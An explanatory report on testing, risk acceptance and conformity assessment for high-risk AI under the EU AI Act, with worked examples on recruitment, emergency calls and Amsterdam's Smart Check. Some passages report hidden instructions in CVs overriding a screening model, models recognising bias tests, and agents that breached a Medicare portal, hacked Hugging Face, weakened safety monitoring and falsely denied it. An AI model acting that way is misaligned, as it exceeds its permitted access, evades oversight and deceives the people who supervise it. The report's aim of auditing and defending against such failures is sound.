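Suppose the tool reads 20,000 CVs a year and 1 per cent contain such an instruction. At those rates, about 192 of the 200 attempts would succeed without protection and up to 12 with it. The second figure holds only for attacks like those in the experiment, and applicants who share tips online will look for more effective ones.

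The same study found that the employer's own staff can be a risk. When users without permission asked to override a decision, they succeeded about 65 per cent of the time without protection and 1 per cent of the time with it. The protection worked better for some models than for others, so the company needs to measure how well it works on its own model.

### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

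Studies disagree on how much a change of wording matters. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most careful test in hiring, found no statistically significant difference between groups in any of its 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. It used 40,726 requests to five current models, covering job applications, loans and medical triage. As in the study by Gao and colleagues, only the names differed between otherwise identical applicants. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four at a time.

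For part of the hiring test, Vohra and Ravikiran rewrote the instructions in two ways. When both groups had the same applications, the new wording shifted the ratings against Black-named applicants by 0.01 points. Their first estimate was 0.32 points, but they then noticed that the two groups had received different applications. A provider that compares subgroups in its own test data could easily make the same mistake.

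Larger changes to the prompt can have more effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese CVs, and that telling the models to be fair did not remove this bias.

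These results are compatible if paraphrasing an instruction matters less than changing the text around it. For the recruitment company, that text changes with every customer, because each employer adds its own job description and perhaps a page about its culture. The company should therefore test with real customers' texts. It also cannot count a fairness instruction in the prompt as a control until a test shows that the instruction works.

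The order in which applicants were listed mattered at least as much as their names. In rankings of four, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised terms, this was roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the data could not establish that the two effects really differed in size. A provider whose tool ranks applicants can detect the order effect by running each ranking several times in different orders, though this costs more.

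### Benchmarks that measure something else

Developers advertise language models with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A provider may cite a high score for "reasoning" or "fairness" as evidence for its own tool. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the quality it names. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, examined how well language model benchmarks establish construct validity. The review warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the tasks are only weakly linked to the named quality, and it offers a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

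A fairness benchmark might, for instance, test whether a model agrees with offensive statements about women. A model that never agrees with them could still give lower scores to CVs with a gap for childcare. The company can use such benchmarks to choose between models, but to show that its tool is fit for use, it has to test the tool on CVs and job descriptions.

### Models that recognise a test

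A tool could also behave better in a test than in use if the model can tell the two apart. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what it was for. When the four applicants in the request were identical except for one detail, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time when answering in their own words, and every time when choosing from a list.

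The researchers also disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, so that no single request looked like an experiment. When the models then answered in their own words, they identified a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. When they chose from a list of answers, they did so 70 per cent of the time. The list had evidently suggested the answer, because the rate was 74 per cent even for rankings that contained no contrast between groups.

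A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The models ranked otherwise identical applicants as equal every time, whether the detail that varied was race or a hobby. Since a tie is the right answer in both cases, this is weak evidence that recognising the test changed their behaviour. Vohra and Ravikiran describe stronger evidence from a 2026 study by Lukk on charitable aid, in which differences between groups grew several times larger once the test was disguised. In their own disguised hiring test, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference.

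It is still unclear whether a model's ability to recognise tests distorts audits of recruitment tools. A provider can largely avoid the question by building its tests from realistic applications of varying quality. It can also compare the results with those of a silent trial on real applicants.

### Agents

The company could now turn its tool into an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through other software. The agent might search the web for an applicant's earlier work, write to former employers and put interviews in the recruiter's calendar. A wrong score has no effect until somebody reads it, but the agent could mistakenly email the applicant's current boss before anyone has a chance to stop it.

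Errors also accumulate. If each step of a 50-step task independently has a 99 per cent chance of going right, the whole task goes right only about 61 per cent of the time. Schnurr adds that agents working together can behave in ways that tests of each model would not reveal, and that agents choose outside services while they run. If the company doesn't know that an agent will visit a website, it cannot test the agent with that site in advance. The website's owner is also unaware that the site has become part of a high-risk system.

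Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". ABC News described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

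The incidents show a kind of failure that a test plan based on the agent's task would probably miss, because the plan checks whether the agent completes the task and not what else it does along the way. They cannot show that a high-risk assessment under the AI Act fails, because none of these agents was a high-risk system assessed under the Act, and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

As with the Cruise accident, a broadly worded hazard such as "the agent enters a system it has no permission to use" would cover these events. Providers can then design the system to limit the damage. For example, the provider could restrict the recruitment agent to a short list of websites and its own passwords, and block each email until a recruiter approves it. The monitoring cases suggest that the logs and the off switch should also be kept where the agent cannot change them.

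*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies have made since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, mentioned another case, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and expects such incidents to recur.

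### What the Code of Practice covers

The Commission can ask these questions because the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains in its safety and security chapter how developers can meet these duties.

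A developer that follows the chapter writes a framework for managing systemic risk and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then evaluates each model against that framework and reports the results to the AI Office. The chapter concentrates on four risks: large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

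The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment that requires a developer to assign four responsibilities within its organisation: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

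All this could make an incident like the Medicare breach less likely, but it does not validate the recruitment tool. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon does not show whether it marks down applicants who studied abroad. The developer also tests the model without the recruitment company's prompt, screening rules and customers. Following the Code creates no presumption that a system built on the model meets Articles 9 to 15.

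One weakness in the evidence about systemic risk is that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, according to an open letter that Uuk summarises. The signatories, who include several civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

### When one company makes both the model and the system

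If the developer of a language model also sells its own recruitment tool, the blind spots largely disappear, because one company holds the training data, update schedule and test results for both. A national authority would still find such a company hard to supervise. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council therefore widened the AI Office's exclusive authority over systems whose model and application come from the same provider. That authority now also covers systems whose model provider and application provider belong to the same undertaking, such as two subsidiaries of one group.

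National authorities still supervise systems related to products under Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems of police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. If a large AI company built the emergency-call tool on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it, but a national authority would do so if the tool also counted as a medical device. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

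Within its area, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some more specific ones. It can:

- order a company to give access to its system and explain it;
- order the company to keep data and documents;
- enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection;
- appoint independent experts and auditors;
- make a company's promises to improve legally binding;
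- impose fines, as well as periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. National authorities still supervise employers that use such a recruitment tool, unless the employer belongs to the same group as the tool's provider.

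The division depends on ownership, not on risk. If the developer bought the recruitment company, supervision of the tool would move from a national authority to the AI Office, even though the software and the applicants would be the same. The AI Office would have direct powers over both the model and the tool, and could compare what the developer knew about the model with what the tool's provider tested. No single authority can see both sides when the recruitment company is independent.

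## How does the evidence become a decision to deploy?

The provider of the finished system decides whether to release it, even if someone else built the underlying model. Article 9(5) allows release only if the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. The provider runs the risk management system, so it must make that judgement.

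CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management prescribes a procedure for setting risk criteria but no level of acceptable risk, so two providers could follow it faithfully and set limits that differ by a factor of ten. Management adopts a policy for setting the criteria. The provider then sets them through separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Non-binding annexes cover criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and the evidence used to support the criteria.

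### How much risk reduction is enough?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this standard is unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard.

Their evidence comes from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to provisions in ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider cost. ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible, with no room for "economic considerations". The industry group for the bodies that certify devices complained that it was now unclear when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document. Those clients still weighed cost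 against safety, but the strict wording led them to hide it from inspectors.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, under which a risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In negligence law, reasonableness depends on the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. An electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current, illustrates the last factor. Lowering its power reduces the risk of burns, but the unit stops working if the power is too low.

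The final text is a compromise. It requires risk reduction "in as far as technically feasible" and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. It omits "reasonably" before "judged", and Article 9(5) mentions neither costs nor benefits. Teichmann's 2026 article, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads it as the engineering rule ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). On this reading, a provider must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

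That reading is workable, but the wording only partly supports it. An expensive measure is still technically feasible, so a strict authority could demand it. The article also sets two separate conditions, so a provider that has done everything feasible must still not release the system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Teichmann notes that the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, to which ALARP is hardest to apply.

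Fraser and Bello y Villarino were also concerned about who makes the judgement. They pointed out that companies have a commercial interest in resolving doubts in their own favour, and gave the example of Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts so as not to fall behind OpenAI. They also pointed out that standards bodies have little experience with human rights. They wanted regulators and affected people to have a say. Parliament's draft provided for "experts and external stakeholders" in this part of Article 9, but the final version does not, so a provider that wants their views has to ask for them on its own initiative.

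### Ceilings, comparisons and ALARP

Most acceptability criteria are of three kinds, and providers can combine them.

A fixed ceiling is a rate of harm that the system may not exceed. Compliance is easy to check, at least for frequent harms, but someone has to justify the number, and the ceiling gives a provider no reason to improve a system that is just below it.

A comparative criterion requires the system to be no worse than whatever it replaces. The provider doesn't have to invent a numerical threshold, but does have to measure how well people do the job now, which organisations rarely do. The criterion also allows the new system to be as flawed as the old arrangement.

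Under ALARP, a provider assesses the next available safety measure instead of the level of risk. It can reject the measure only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the harm prevented, so it may have to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than that harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that some practitioners require a greater disproportion as the risk grows, and they think this suits AI, which has many improbable but very serious risks.

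### A number for automated vehicles

EU law contains a numerical criterion for one kind of AI system, fully automated vehicles, to which the AI Act's own requirements hardly apply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs their approval. A footnote in it suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, for bringing them to market.

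The footnote describes the figure as "indicative", and manufacturers may use other metrics and methods. Under the binding rule, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. The amendment mainly concerns automated valet parking, for which the approval authority, not the manufacturer, now sets the pass and fail criteria for tests.

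The JRC, the Commission's research centre, explains in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data. It therefore does not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform, or what current technology can do, although under the regulation manufacturers are to consider both where data exist. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver is a stricter benchmark. The JRC adds that society may be less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles than of ordinary crashes, and that manufacturers could tighten their criteria over time.

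The unit matters too. A limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour allows a shuttle that averages 10 kilometres an hour five times as many deaths per kilometre as one that averages 50. A rate also does not limit total deaths. If each vehicle runs for 4,000 hours a year, a fleet of 1,500 that just meets the criterion would cause 0.6 deaths a year, and a fleet of a million would cause 400.

International rules are moving towards the stricter comparison. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them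 object within six months.

### The call tool under each criterion

No official limit applies to the emergency-call tool, so its provider must choose one. Suppose it allows at most 5 per cent of cardiac arrests to go unrecognised. With the first version, unrecognised arrests fall from 320 to 120 a year, but among second-language callers they rise from 48 to 60. The redesign, which adds retraining and a prompt for unclear calls, should reduce the number among second-language callers to 32 and the total to 92.

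| Criterion | First version | Redesigned version (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% unrecognised, all callers | Pass (3%) | Pass (2.3%) |
| At most 5% unrecognised, each group | Fail (15% of second-language arrests) | Fail (8%) |
| No worse than without the tool, all callers | Pass (120 against 320) | Pass (92 against 320) |
| No worse than without the tool, each group | Fail (60 against 48) | Pass (32 against 48) |
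| ALARP | Fail | Depends on the cost of the next improvement |

The ceiling for each group produces the oddest result, because it would rule out the redesigned tool for missing 8 per cent of arrests reported by second-language callers and leave these callers with dispatchers who miss 12 per cent on their own. A ceiling makes sense when the alternative is to do without the activity, as with a new chemical plant, but emergency calls will come in with or without the tool.

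Under ALARP, the first version fails because cheap improvements are available. If retraining and the prompt together cost €300,000 and last three years, they would prevent 84 arrests from going unrecognised, at about €3,600 each. For the redesigned version, suppose that new recordings costing €5 million would cut the group's unrecognised arrests from 32 to 7 a year, the same rate as for native speakers. Over three years, that is about €67,000 per arrest, or €670,000 per life if recognition saves one patient in ten. ALARP cannot settle whether this spending is required until somebody decides what a life is worth, and it has no obvious way to price equal treatment.

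The comparison for each group is the most defensible minimum. It prevents the provider from justifying harm to a minority by a benefit to the majority, and the redesigned tool passes it. The provider can then use ALARP to decide how much further to reduce the risk. The comparison was already in the test plan, so the provider is not picking it to suit the results.

Each month of redesign means about 17 more unrecognised arrests than releasing the first version would, with about 18 more among native speakers and one fewer among second-language callers. The provider could avoid this increase by switching on the first version for native speakers only. Then 108 arrests a year would go unrecognised, fewer than if everybody used it, and neither group would be worse off than before. But dispatchers would have to sort callers by language, which could itself be discriminatory. A less objectionable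 stopgap is to switch the tool off whenever the transcript has a low confidence score, whoever is calling.

### The overall residual risk

The provider also has to judge all the remaining risks together. The JRC warns in its guidance on automated vehicles that simply adding residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions. For the call tool, deaths and unequal treatment can't be added because they have no common unit. The risks also affect one another, since false alerts make dispatchers less likely to act on real ones.

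The forecast for the redesigned tool assumes that dispatchers act on every correct alert. Among second-language callers, the tool would correctly flag 320 arrests a year, and 32 of the arrests it misses would go unrecognised. The limit is 48 unrecognised arrests, so dispatchers can overlook at most 16 of the 320, or 5 per cent. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who saw an alert failed to recognise about 7 per cent of arrests. At that rate, second-language callers would be worse off with the redesigned tool than with no tool.

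Assessing each hazard separately would not reveal this, because the false alert rate and the miss rate could each look tolerable. It is better to measure the final outcome with the whole system in use. A trial that counts unrecognised cardiac arrests in each group includes the effects of false alerts and extra prompts on dispatchers, so these don't have to be modelled. Risks that are too rare for a trial to measure, such as dropped calls, still need separate estimates.

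### The safety case

Someone has to explain why the provider's hazard table, test results, trial and several assumptions support a decision to deploy. Many safety engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The AI Act doesn't require a safety case, but the draft UN rules on automated driving do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the parts of the required safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

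A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the tool leaves no group of callers worse off in this control room". In the argument, the provider breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they are enough to establish it. Evidence supports the smallest claims. A good safety case also records doubts, which are specific reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence is sound. For each doubt, the provider finds more evidence, narrows the claim, or explains why it accepts the doubt.

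Researchers at the University of York published a method for machine learning in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the safety case for an emergency braking system, follows it. AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces evidence and a part of the argument. For the call tool, a sketch might look like this:

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
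|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model only raises alerts, and dispatchers make every decision | Hazard analysis of the dispatch room | Dispatchers may treat silence as a sign that all is well |
| Safety requirements | Missing under 20% of second-language arrests is enough to protect this group | Calculation from dispatchers' records | The records come from one city |
| Data | The recordings represent the people who call | Counts by language and control room | No recordings of calls from smartwatches |
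| Model training | The team chose a suitable model and alert setting | Log of the versions it tried | The setting implies a price for false alerts that nobody has approved |
| Verification | The model meets the requirements on new calls | Tests on calls kept out of training | Few second-language arrests, so a wide margin of error |
| Deployment | The model works as part of the service | Silent trial, acted calls | Dispatchers may overlook correct alerts |

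For example, the provider can use acted arrests to address the last doubt. To be 95 per cent confident that dispatchers overlook no more than 5 per cent of correct alerts, it needs about 60 acted arrests in which they overlook none, or about 95 if the test is planned to allow one overlooked alert. Dispatchers probably do better on acted calls than on real ones, so some doubt would remain even if they overlooked none. The provider could then limit its claim to one control room and collect real cases there before expanding.

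AMLAS focuses on the machine-learning component and starts from the safety requirements of the wider system. For this tool, the greatest danger is how dispatchers react to the component's output, so the provider would also need a safety argument about the dispatch room. Without it, a complete AMLAS file could support deploying a tool that makes some callers worse off.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

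Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Providers have a further motive to do this because they want to sell the product. Leveson wants analysts to look instead for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after some thirty years of flying.

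Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and he did not conclude that safety cases should be abandoned. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind authors to look for risks. Recorded doubts serve the same purpose, particularly if someone with no stake in the release writes them. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that a team without one has the same biases but leaves no written argument for others to challenge.

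The Nimrod review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail in the way Leveson describes. It cannot show how often this happens or whether the alternatives work better, and controlled comparisons are scarce. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass and fail criteria. A biased safety case will therefore do more damage under these rules than in a system of fixed tests.

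### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2023, Amsterdam had to decide whether to deploy Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and aggregated results. Such a system would probably be high-risk under the AI Act, since Annex III covers the evaluation of eligibility for public benefits.

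Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government used an algorithm to find fraud and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children.

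The team took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that these data could contain the caseworkers' biases, and that over half of the cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

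The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Testing for bias could not have resolved this objection, because it was about whether the project was acceptable at all.

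The city then had to define fairness. These are figures for the first model, which show why the choice mattered:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

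The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, which requires wrongful investigations to fall evenly across groups. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to face a wrongful investigation, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men also fared worse than women.

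The team also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, the team gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the correlation between migration background and errors in the data used to retrain the model. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

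Other gaps widened after the reweighting. The figures in the table imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent while keeping every correct flag, only 28 per cent of the flags against non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, and the gap on the last measure would have grown from 6 to 12 points. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially. Parents also did worse, but the city had not checked for that.

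Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could disadvantage combined groups, such as migrant women. The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. It promised in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry to determine afterwards whether the new method was better for Amsterdam's citizens.

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that it increased the number of people sent to investigators and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

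Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Sources also disagree on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, a fair comparison would be difficult. The journalists' analysis is more detailed, but it depends on results that the city calculated for them and could not fully reproduce.

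"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. At those rates, a pilot of this size could not have shown whether the model was biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing.

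The city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Given the evidence, stopping was reasonable. The model had shown neither of the benefits that were supposed to justify it, and further testing would have exposed real applicants to wrongful investigations. But stopping also returned the work to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, objected that going back to the old, biased process was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, added that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed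 it several times.

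## Who checks the provider's decision, and how well does checking work?

Amsterdam judged Smart Check itself, and outsiders could examine that judgement only because the city gave its files to journalists. The AI Act would have required more paperwork but no outside approval, because Article 43 lets the provider of a system that screens benefit applications carry out the conformity assessment alone. The same is true for almost all the systems in Annex III. A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates for this work, checks mainly biometric systems and products that already needed outside inspection.

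### The routes in Article 43

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or emergency calls | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| All other biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body |
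| Products under Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can write itself when standards are missing or inadequate. If a biometric system is meant for police, migration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications for the time being. If neither these nor the late standards are in place on 2 December 2027, every provider of a biometric system in Annex III will need a notified body. Once the standards arrive, these providers can assess their own systems instead, even though the systems will be no less dangerous.

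For products, the AI requirements become part of the existing procedure, so the body that inspects a lift would also inspect the camera system that holds its doors. But some product laws let a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of going to a notified body. In a recital to their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council confirmed that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains high-risk AI. Under Article 43(3), the standards they follow must also cover the AI requirements, so manufacturers cannot use this option until those standards are finished.

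As a system that classifies emergency calls, the call tool needs only its provider's own assessment. If it is also a medical device, the amendment requires the provider to follow the device procedure, which normally involves a notified body when software informs decisions about life-threatening conditions. Both classifications depend on the purpose the provider gives the tool. A provider could therefore be tempted to describe it as software for sorting calls, to avoid having an outsider see before release that second-language callers are worse off with it.

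### What a notified body examines

A provider that assesses itself follows Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It doesn't have to send the result to anyone for approval.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the body needs the training, validation and test data for its task, the provider must give it full access, remotely if necessary. The body can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.

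Access to the trained model and its parameters is harder to get. The notified body must make a reasoned request, and may do so only after exhausting all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance. This restriction protects trade secrets and barely affects the body's ability to measure how often a system fails, since it can run the system on new cases. The restriction hinders the body more when it wants to know why the system fails, or whether the system has a weakness that ordinary cases would not trigger.

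These rights also apply within the product procedures. They are most useful when the provider built its own model. A company that has put another developer's language model into a medical device may have no training data to hand over, and the notified body would then depend on whatever access the company negotiated with that developer.

A system that passes the assessment receives a certificate, which is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and can be renewed. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

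### Declaration, marking and registration

Whichever route applies, the provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking and registers most Annex III systems in the public EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section, and member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

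The CE marking looks the same after a self-assessment as after an inspection, except that a notified body's identification number follows it if such a body took part. A hospital or town hall can look for that number to find out whether anyone independent has examined the system.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may authorise the use of a system for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission, as long as they request it without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard the results. For products under Section A of Annex I, only the exceptions in the product law apply.

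The exception suspends the procedure, but the authority may still give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. It is hard to see how an authority could reach that conclusion in a few days when the provider, which knows the system far better, has not finished its own assessment.

### How many authorities are in place?

Each member state had to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies, by 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, found on 17 June 2026 that nine of the 27 member states had designated both. Twelve, including France and Germany, had made partial progress, such as having a bill before parliament, and six had designated neither.

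The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), several countries still had no authority for certain AI systems when the amendment came out in July. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that in November governments were still reporting on these appointments to the board that coordinates them. By contrast, all 27 member states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

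These figures cover authorities, not notified bodies, which the Commission lists in a separate database called NANDO. A testing company can become a notified body only through a notifying authority, and in June a company in Austria or Belgium had no national authority to apply to.

In 2026, Parliament and the Council tried to speed up the designation of assessment bodies. A body that already inspects products under Section A of Annex I may use a single application where the product law provides for one. Under certain conditions, it may also assess AI systems in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the requirements apply to these products, so it helps manufacturers that want an early assessment. The bodies will still need a proper designation by the time most manufacturers come to them. The Commission is responsible for carrying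 out the outside assessment of systems that need one and are under the AI Office's supervision.

### The dispute over self-assessment

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission defended self-assessment mainly by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It thought internal checks before release, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, would be reasonable at that early stage. Parliament and the Council kept this approach, explaining in the Act's recitals that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, whereas the uses in Annex III carry different kinds of risk.

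Cost was another, weaker reason not to require outside checks. The Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of its value. Unless that estimate was far too low, many providers could afford one. A shortage of competent inspectors is a better reason, since a certificate from an incompetent one would only give false reassurance.

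The third argument is liability. A provider that signs the declaration can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and victims may sue for damages. This gives it a reason to be careful about harms that people notice and can trace to the system. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products, including software, released from 9 December 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, and a rejected job applicant will rarely learn that the software was the cause.

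In their joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called instead for third-party assessment of high-risk systems as a general rule. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) were also critical, pointing out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that even biometric systems could escape third-party assessment once standards existed.

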